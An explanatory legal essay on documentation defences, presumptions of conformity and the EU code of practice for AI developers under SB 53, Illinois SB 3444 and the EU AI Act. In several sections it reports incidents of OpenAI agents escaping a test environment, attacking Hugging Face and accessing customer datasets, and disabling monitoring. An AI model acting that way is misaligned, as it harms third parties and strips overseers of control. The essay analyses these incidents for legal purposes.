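# Documentation compliance as a liability shield or presumption of conformity

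## What it means for a document to count as compliance

Many safety laws oblige companies to record how they test a product and what risks they found. Some also contain a documentation defence, which is any rule that improves a company's legal position once it has produced the required documents or followed a recognised code. The benefit ranges from a smaller fine to complete immunity. In AI law, the documents are mostly standards and codes that an outside body has written, or safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. A safety framework describes how the developer tests for severe risks, what thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model crosses them.

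California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category.

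In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a court filing summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

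Since then, OpenAI has cited its documents, but so far more in public statements about other complaints than to defend itself over the attack. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused it of releasing models without the promised risk tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and cited its system cards and safety frameworks. On 16 November California sued over the attack itself. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who responded by listing the technical and independent reports the company had published since the incident, along with stronger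 safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

If OpenAI could prove that it had followed every line of its May framework, that would answer a charge of failing to follow the framework, for which SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It would not by itself answer the state's public nuisance claim, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Another legislature could have given the same document much greater legal effect.

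### Six legal effects, from weakest to strongest

The table starts from the usual rule that whoever brings a lawsuit has to prove their case. "Opponent" means whoever is proceeding against the company.

| Effect of the document | What the company must prove | What its opponent must prove | If neither proves anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating factor in a fine | Its commitments, once an infringement is established | The infringement | No fine |
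| Evidence of compliance | Nothing, though the document may tip the balance | The violation | The opponent loses, as it would have without the document |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it followed the standard or code | That the company fell short of the law all the same | No presumption arises and the usual burden decides |
| Affirmative defence | Every element of the defence | The violation | The opponent loses, but if it proves the violation and the company proves nothing, the company loses |
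| Deemed compliance | That it met the substitute condition | That the company did not meet that condition | No deeming, and the usual burden decides |
| Immunity | The conditions of the immunity, unless the statute says otherwise | Any exception that the statute leaves to the opponent | The drafting decides |

A mitigating factor matters only after a company is found to have broken the law. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the EU AI Act's rule on fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. When it sets the amount, it must take into account commitments the provider made in a code of practice. For a provider with a turnover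 of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, and the commitments affect only how much the Commission imposes up to that limit. The wording doesn't require the Commission to reduce the fine because of them, so a commitment that a provider signed and then broke might count against it.

Evidence of compliance bears on whether there was a violation at all. Article 53(4) of the AI Act, reproduced by the legal site activeMind.legal, lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Signing the code does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Recital 117, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. American courts reach a similar position without an AI statute. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*,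 a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, cites decisions that admit industry standards and advisory guidelines as relevant to reasonable care but do not treat them as conclusive. A minority of states refuse to consider them in strict liability cases, where the claimant does not have to show carelessness.

Under a rebuttable presumption, once a company shows that it followed the standard, the court or regulator must accept that it met the law until someone rebuts the presumption. The value of the presumption depends on who had the burden of proof to begin with. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must demonstrate compliance before they put a system on the market, so a presumption of conformity relieves them of most of that work. In an ordinary American negligence claim, the injured person already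 has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of care adds little unless the statute also makes it hard to rebut. Drafters have to state expressly what rebuttal requires, because some presumptions end as soon as the opponent produces any contrary evidence, while others hold until the opponent persuades the court.

An affirmative defence is harder on the company in one respect, because the company must raise and prove it. It still ranks higher because it can defeat liability even when the opponent has fully proved a violation. Texas gives this defence to developers and deployers that comply with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework. Colorado's original AI Act offered something similar.

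Under deemed compliance, the law treats one fact as if it were another, so evidence about the second fact stops mattering. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) contains such a clause. Under the bill, a developer that has produced a protocol substantially like the one it describes counts as compliant if the developer "agrees to be bound" by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models. Because the condition is the agreement itself, a claimant's evidence that the developer had kept its EU commitments badly would not be relevant under the clause.

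The same bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through certain weapons or autonomous criminal conduct. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, adhere to it before release, publish a transparency report summarising its assessments, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill is not law; the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records that the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026.

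SB 3444 does not assign the burden of proof. If the record is empty, the developer pays nothing when the claimant must prove recklessness, but may be liable when it must prove that it was not reckless. Who bears the burden could therefore decide a billion-dollar case, and it also affects how much a developer wants a record to exist.

### Regulators, claimants and prosecutors

A documentation defence works only against the parties its wording covers, and drafters choose very different ones. Article 101 concerns only fines by the Commission. Colorado's original defence applied to actions by the state attorney general. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that Fryc describes would instead protect a developer from product liability suits if it submitted a data sheet on its system's training data, foreseeable risks and test results to the attorney general.

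Even if the wording is generous, there are reasons for the protection to apply against a regulator but not against an injured person. A regulator asks whether the company broke a particular rule, while an injured person seeking compensation has to show carelessness or a defective product. A company can follow every rule and still be careless, because whoever wrote the rules may not have foreseen the danger. The injured person also took no part in the process that led the regulator to approve the company's conduct, and courts do not ordinarily bind people to the outcome of proceedings in which they had no say. In the EU, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so claims for damages are brought under laws other than the AI Act, whose presumption covers the Act's own obligations.

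For many offences, a prosecutor must prove a state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and compliance documents bear directly on this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could answer an accusation of recklessness by showing that it had followed an accepted industry standard, voluntary ethics guides and professional advice. Such compliance is only evidence, and industry norms can also count against a developer. The paper notes that norms are already forming around red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), risk analysis and outside audits, which gives a court a baseline for judging anyone who did less.

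The protection applies only against the opponent named in the statute, but others can also get hold of the document. A claimant or prosecutor can read a published framework as easily as a regulator can, and can usually obtain internal records through the courts.

### The argument for protection

Courts have long admitted internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence against manufacturers, to prove that they knew of a risk or could have foreseen it, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. The paper proposes going further for AI by treating the existence of safety logs and risk assessments as creating a duty to act on them.

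Lawyers warn clients that written records of a danger can be used against them in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes guidance from the legal publisher FindLaw about an engineer who notices a possible liability in a design and emails a supervisor. The guidance treats the email as the problem because it may implicate the company in a later lawsuit. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the 1981 California appeal over the Ford Pinto, as precedent for a company losing partly because of its internal documents. A company can reduce its legal exposure by fixing a danger or by having no record of it. Having no record is usually cheaper, and it is cheapest when the company never tests for the danger.

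AI developers have a new reason to think this way. In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own words, including Anthropic's warning, in the registration statement for its share offering, that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite. California's attorney general likewise uses OpenAI's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

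According to the state's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but had publicly disclosed 27. The attorney general treats the gap as part of a deception. An advocate of liability protection would call it the predictable result of a system in which any disclosure may be used in a complaint, and would say that a legislature wanting the other incidents made public has to reduce the legal risk of publishing them.

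On this view, the public grants protection by giving up some penalties or legal claims, and in return learns of dangers while there is still time to act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the clearest version of this exchange, modelled on existing regimes. Under it, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

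### The argument against it

If a document earns a company legal protection, the company has a strong incentive to produce the cheapest one that qualifies. Thorough testing costs money and may reveal a problem that delays a release. A thin protocol takes a few weeks of a lawyer's time, and it provides the same protection as long as both meet the statutory description. Under SB 3444, the protocol need contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer may redact trade secrets and proprietary information. No one is responsible for judging the quality of the testing. A careful developer would therefore spend more than a careless competitor without gaining any legal advantage.

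Standards from outside bodies limit this problem because the company does not write its own test, but they shift it to whoever writes the standard. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* describes European standardisation as led by industry bodies, and quotes earlier research on how the presumption of conformity makes every other route to compliance slower and more expensive. Companies will therefore converge on the standard, even if it is weak.

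The other half of the objection is that a rule of deemed compliance or a broad immunity stops courts from judging whether precautions were adequate, even after an accident has produced the best evidence yet on that question. Courts have sometimes found a whole industry's practice inadequate. In the classic American example, which *Operational Agency* borrows for AI, tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the custom of the trade. Fryc lists punitive damages cases in which manufacturers had followed industry standards but could not rely on them: one had resisted safer designs on economic grounds, another knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn, and a third knowingly endangered people. In each case, the court could consider the manufacturer's conduct as well as its compliance with the standard.

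### Where the two sides part

Both arguments assume, probably correctly, that the legal risk of keeping records affects what companies write down. Casper and colleagues accept that companies have an incentive to suppress records, but conclude instead that the state should require the documentation, give regulators the unredacted version, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. Failing to produce the documentation would then be a violation, and the state would not have to offer immunity in exchange for disclosure.

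That argument is strong for a company that would otherwise write nothing, but weaker for one that would write something vague. SB 53 already requires a framework, and OpenAI's, with its four categories and three tiers, was specific enough for the Midas Project to check the releases against it and find the tiers missing. If the framework had promised only to "consider" such risks, the watchdog would have had much less to check. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vague documents even when the law requires a framework without offering protection in return, and protection adds to that incentive. Whether the gain in candour outweighs this effect depends on how the expected cost of a damaging record compares with the cost of real testing.

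Advocates of protection tend to overlook that SB 3444 would reward published summaries, while the records lawyers warn against are internal, such as an engineer's email or an alarming test result. Recklessness forfeits immunity under the bill, and an email written before release that describes a grave risk could be a claimant's best proof of recklessness. A developer would therefore still have a motive to discourage such emails, though less of one if it could show in the same file that it had acted on the warning. The audit-based model comes closer to addressing this problem because it protects developers on the condition that they find and correct violations.

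## Relying on the EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not create a presumption of conformity, though many people still believe it does. When the EU's legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they wrote in recital 41 of the final text that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the EU, 2026).

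A signatory to the code gets a recognised way to argue that it complies, a promise of more trusting supervision and possibly a smaller fine. The European Commission can still question signatories. This autumn it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, about specific safety incidents.

### What the Act grants

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. These providers must assess and reduce the severe risks their models pose, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

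Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with these added duties until a harmonised standard exists, just as Article 53(4) allows for the basic duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

If a signatory promises to test each new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and does so, it can hand over its safety framework and test results, which will give the Commission good reason to think that the company assessed this risk properly. The Commission may still decide that the safeguards were too weak to satisfy Article 55, and it would not first have to rebut a presumption of conformity.

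Breaching the code is not in itself an infringement of the Act. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act or obstructing supervision. A signatory that skips a promised test loses its best evidence of compliance, but it may still try to show that it met the Act's requirements in another way.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Act sets no scale of discounts for commitments under the code, so nobody can quantify how much signing would reduce a fine until the Commission fines a signatory.

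Article 93 offers providers of models with systemic risk firmer protection than signing the code, which cannot close a matter with the Commission. Once the Commission has opened a formal dialogue about a risk, the provider can offer to take specific safety measures. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the matter by declaring that it has no further grounds for action.

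### The dispute over an "approved" code

Until this summer, lawyers could not be sure that the code had even the limited effect described above. The Act referred to an "approved" code, and the original Article 56(6) contained two procedures that might count as approval. In the first, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and the AI Board (which represents the member states) assessed whether a code adequately covered the providers' duties. In the second, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a more formal legal measure, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

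One of the law professors who co-chaired the drafting of the code's copyright rules later analysed whether providers could rely on the code without an implementing act. He had an interest in the answer, since his own work would have had no legal force if an implementing act was needed. The wording favoured that reading, because only the provision on implementing acts used the verb "approve". The Commission's published FAQ also tied the code's usefulness as proof to an implementing act. But in guidelines issued eight days after the code, the Commission wrote that providers could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

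The professor preferred the second view because the General Data Protection Regulation, which seems to have influenced the drafting of Article 56, separates the approval of a code from the grant of general validity. He also thought it sensible for a simple procedure to have a modest legal effect and a formal act a larger one. If only an implementing act counted, the favourable assessment of 1 August 2025 was not enough, and signatories could not use the code to demonstrate compliance.

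The meaning of "general validity" was even harder to determine, because the Act did not define it. The professor read it as making the code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. He advised the Commission to grant the code general validity only if it had proved effective and no adequate alternative had emerged. His reading gives the phrase some effect, but Articles 53 and 55 expressly allow alternative means, and it would be odd if the Commission could use an implementing act to abolish an option that the legislators had written into the Act.

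The July amendment overtook both disputes. The new Article 56(6) no longer provides for an implementing act or general validity. Instead, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Under Recital 41, providers should be able to rely on a code "assessed as adequate". (The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but evidently means 55(2).) According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission's power to fine these providers began six days later, so the earlier uncertainty is unlikely to decide a case. Older commentary on the code is unreliable on this point. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the wording.

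The August 2025 assessment isn't permanent. The Commission must keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims, and the drafters expected a review at least every two years. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can impose its own common rules.

### From signature to documents

A provider signs the code by completing an AI Office form that commits it to follow the version published on 10 July 2025. The form reserves a right to opt out within a certain period. Twenty-six companies signed at the first invitation, including Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

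The code has three separately written chapters, and the provider's duties determine which ones it needs.

| Chapter | Duties in the Act | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | A model documentation form, with information for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model |
| Copyright | Article 53(1)(c) | A copyright policy |
| Safety and Security | Article 55, for models with systemic risk | A Safety and Security Framework for the company, a Model Report for each model, and reports of serious incidents |

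The third chapter requires the most work. Its Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that risk management works. The provider must describe the allocation in its framework.

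A company could write four job titles into a framework with little effort. The code partly guards against this by requiring that the people with those responsibilities have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Office can therefore ask how many people the head of assurance had and whether they could run their own tests. The Commission's report includes a detailed checklist for allocating these responsibilities, which makes it harder for a signatory to argue that the commitment was vague.

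Signing all three chapters of the code does not cover all of a provider's obligations. Every provider, signatory or not, must also publish a summary of its training data, using a template that the AI Office wrote separately from the code. The code also covers only duties that apply to models. Under the July amendment, the AI Office supervises many of the AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, but following the code does not show compliance with the separate rules for those systems. A different code covers the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

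The Commission has promised to place more trust in providers that sign the code, and says it will focus its supervision of them on whether they keep their commitments. Other providers must explain their alternative measures and may receive more requests for information. This describes how the Commission intends to use its discretion, and a signatory could not rely on it as a defence if the Commission changed its approach.

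Whether the code deserves this trust depends partly on who wrote it. Thirteen independent experts drafted it over about ten months. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session, but only developers had dedicated workshops with the experts. Unlike a European standards committee, the experts did not need a consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed. The professor who co-chaired the copyright work nevertheless accepts that the final text already reflected the "red lines" of all the main players, which explains how signing and assessment took only three weeks. He thinks the process gave the code reasonable legitimacy but left accountability unclear. Nobody held a formal vote, and no single body controlled the drafting, signing and assessment, so those involved can blame one another if the code proves too weak.

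### One request, three providers

Suppose the AI Office asks OpenAI, xAI and Meta how each protects its most capable model from theft and how each complies with copyright law.

OpenAI signed the whole code. Two days before the Commission's powers began, it explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. It can answer both questions from documents the code already requires it to hold. The AI Office would then want to know whether OpenAI had done what those documents describe.

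xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. On theft it is in the same position as OpenAI. On copyright it has no chapter to rely on and must demonstrate compliance by alternative means, as the Commission announced when xAI signed. The Act provides for partial signing only in the opposite case, where a provider whose models pose no systemic risk leaves out the safety commitments. The Commission accepted xAI's choice all the same, and a court challenge is hard to imagine because the arrangement suits the companies that use it.

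Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, so it has to justify its approach to both questions from scratch. Its safeguards might be as good as OpenAI's, and the Act allows it to prove that. In practice it would probably have to compare its measures with the code's, since the code is the only benchmark the Commission has found adequate. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

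Meta's position may also depend on how it releases its models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported in October that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights of its newest model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and that how Meta files in Europe would depend on this choice. The Act relieves providers of openly licensed models of some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk, so the choice probably matters less for a frontier model than Constantin suggests.

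If the Commission later fined all three companies, OpenAI could ask for its commitments on both subjects to be considered, and xAI could ask the same for security only. Meta would have no code commitments to offer, but it could still propose binding measures under Article 93 before the Commission imposed a fine.

Signing the code mainly spares a careful company from having to defend its choice of compliance method before anyone examines what it did. Signing also gives the AI Office a list of commitments to check, so a company that expects to break them might be better off not signing.

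### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A provider therefore can't protect weak documentation by withholding it.

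Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced". He warned that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Few staff are available to do this. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The July amendment requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any particular sum.

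The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Although the code is voluntary, its chapters already shape what the AI Office expects of companies that have not signed it.

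Providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She would not name the recipients but said some providers received no such request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

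More than 30 developers that had not published the training data summary or had ignored informal questions also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. If a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a second, stricter request and then fine the company for not answering.

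The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more pointed, and followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, an October report by Euronews (2026), treated the cases as the first test of the Act's limits. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office acted after judging the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. This is the clearest evidence so far of how much a signatory's own documents achieve after an incident, since the AI Office began its inquiry with them and then asked for more.

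The Commission went back to both companies in November. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. To answer these questions, a company has to show that what it learned from an incident changed its practices, not only that it has a framework.

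By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

The companies may have a defence that does not depend on the code. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act regulates providers that place models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI could argue that an internal experiment falls outside the Act. The argument would be weaker for a model already on sale, and Stan reported that one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If the Act does not cover models before they reach the market, any promise in the code about a model still in development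 goes further than the law requires, and the Commission would have trouble fining any signatory for breaking it.

Providers that want credit for following the code may need records in the 2030s to prove what they tested in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

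### The problem of self-declaration

Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests, where necessary, with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

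The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider makes that calculation, so an error or a convenient assumption could let it avoid the obligations in Article 55 and the longest chapter of the code. The evaluation results in a Model Report likewise come from a company that wants to release the model. Refusing to sign the code would not solve either problem, because non-signatories also write their own accounts of their alternative measures for the Commission.

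The Commission can already test a model itself under Article 92, so the letter's complaint is mainly about capacity and will. The figure of 36 staff supports the complaint about capacity, since it is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, before counting the work of evaluating models. The Commission has taken some steps that reduce its dependence on what companies choose to report. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In September the Commission also joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). This suggests that the Commission does not think self-declaration is enough.

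Verification would catch a false number, but Martino Lena points out that it could miss the developer's judgments behind the number. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. An official who reruns a test can confirm that a model scored below the company's danger threshold without learning why the company chose that threshold. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where they could at least be present when developers make these choices.

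## Relying on harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

A company has to follow a harmonised standard to get the presumption of conformity, which the code of practice cannot provide. As of late 2026, the AI Act has one such standard, and the high-risk system rules it supports do not apply until December 2027.

The presumption of conformity is much older than the Act. Until the mid-1980s, European legislators wrote technical specifications into directives, product by product, and every government had to agree to them. In May 1985 the member states adopted a "new approach", under which legislation would state only the essential requirements, for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and European standards bodies would specify the guards, tests and measurements. Following the standards would remain voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product built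 to them met the law. A manufacturer could choose another design if it proved that design safe enough.

The EU overhauled the system in 2008 and kept this division of labour. The AI Act applies it to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, while Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices and toys, that may contain AI as a safety component. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, no public authority evaluates and authorises these systems before sale. Even a company that tests its product in a sandbox, under a regulator's supervision, does not gain a presumption of conformity by doing so.

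### What Article 40 gives

Under Article 40(1), authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act if it conforms to a harmonised standard, or part of one, whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers those requirements, which concern risk management (Article 9), data (10), technical documentation (11), logging (12), information for users (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

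For example, a provider that follows a logging standard only has to show that its logs match the standard. The authority then has to explain why the logs still fall short of Article 12.

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes its reference. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the AI standards, adopted the first one, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard took legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission had published its reference. A company that had followed it in August could have shown good practice but could not have invoked the presumption.

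EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, may also fall outside the presumption in Article 40(1). That presumption covers only Section 2, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, in Section 3. In its request for the standards, the European Commission likewise described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for "Sections 2 and 3". The legislators evidently assumed that the presumption extends to Article 17, and an authority is unlikely to argue otherwise once the Commission has cited the standard. Relying on that assumption alone would still be risky for a company.

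The amendment changed several of the provisions that matter to a provider relying on standards.

| Provision | What it does | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1) | Requires a technical file before sale, which small and medium-sized companies may submit in simplified form | Simplified form extended to somewhat larger companies ("small mid-caps") |
| Article 40(1) | Grants the presumption | None |
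| Article 40(2) | Governs the Commission's requests for standards | The Commission must also request standards that serve the AI Act and other product laws together |
| Article 42(3) | Deems a system compliant with Article 15 on cybersecurity if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act | New |
| Article 43(3) | Governs the assessment of AI in regulated products | Rewritten, with assessment of the quality management system added |
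| Article 82 | Lets authorities act against a compliant system that presents a risk | None |

Article 42(3) gives stronger protection than Article 40 because it deems a system compliant if the system meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. An authority can dispute only whether the system meets those conditions.

The amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. But until machinery has AI standards of its own, a system that follows the AI Act's standards will also have a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

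### Self-assessment and the technical file

For most Annex III systems, including those used in hiring, credit and education, Article 43(2) lets the provider assess its own compliance without outside review. The provider checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17 and compares its technical file with the requirements in Section 2. It also checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

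An authority will ask for the technical file if something goes wrong, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Annex IV prescribes its contents, which include the system's design, its training data, its test results and a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. Where the provider has not applied a standard, it must describe its own solution in detail. Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity to systems that conform to the standard, so listing a standard is not enough. The file therefore needs test results and design records showing that the system meets each relevant clause.

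For some systems, standards also determine whether the provider may assess itself. A provider of biometric systems can choose self-assessment under Article 43(1) only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body, an outside certifier approved by a member state. With only a quality management standard available, a biometrics company could not yet choose self-assessment.

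Article 43(3) is stricter for AI inside regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Section 2. Partial coverage still gives a partial presumption of conformity under Article 40, but it does not let the manufacturer avoid outside assessment.

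### A requirement only partly covered

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires the software to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* covers security and sets criteria for judging whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given security aim. Suppose also that the Commission has cited the finished standard in the Official Journal and that the company follows it completely.

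If an authority suspects that outsiders could corrupt the training data, it now has to rebut the presumption of conformity, provided the standard covers that kind of attack. No presumption applies if the authority suspects that the software misjudges applicants who took several years off work, because that concerns accuracy. The company must then prove with its own evidence that the level of accuracy is appropriate. The standard also does not help the company with Article 14, which requires human oversight, if recruiters accept the ranking without looking at the applications.

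The company can find these limits before it relies on the standard. Harmonised standards normally include an annex that matches their clauses to the legal requirements they cover, and the Commission can add restrictions when it publishes a standard's reference. Article 17 also requires the provider to set out, in its quality management system, how it will meet any requirement the standards don't cover. For the ranking software, that would mean choosing an accuracy measure, testing the software on different groups of applicants and recording why the result is good enough for the intended use.

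### How the presumption gives way

An authority can rebut the presumption in an individual case. If it has reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates the system under Article 79. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It must also tell the Commission and the other member states whether the breach stems from a shortcoming in a harmonised standard, in which case the provider may have followed the standard fully.

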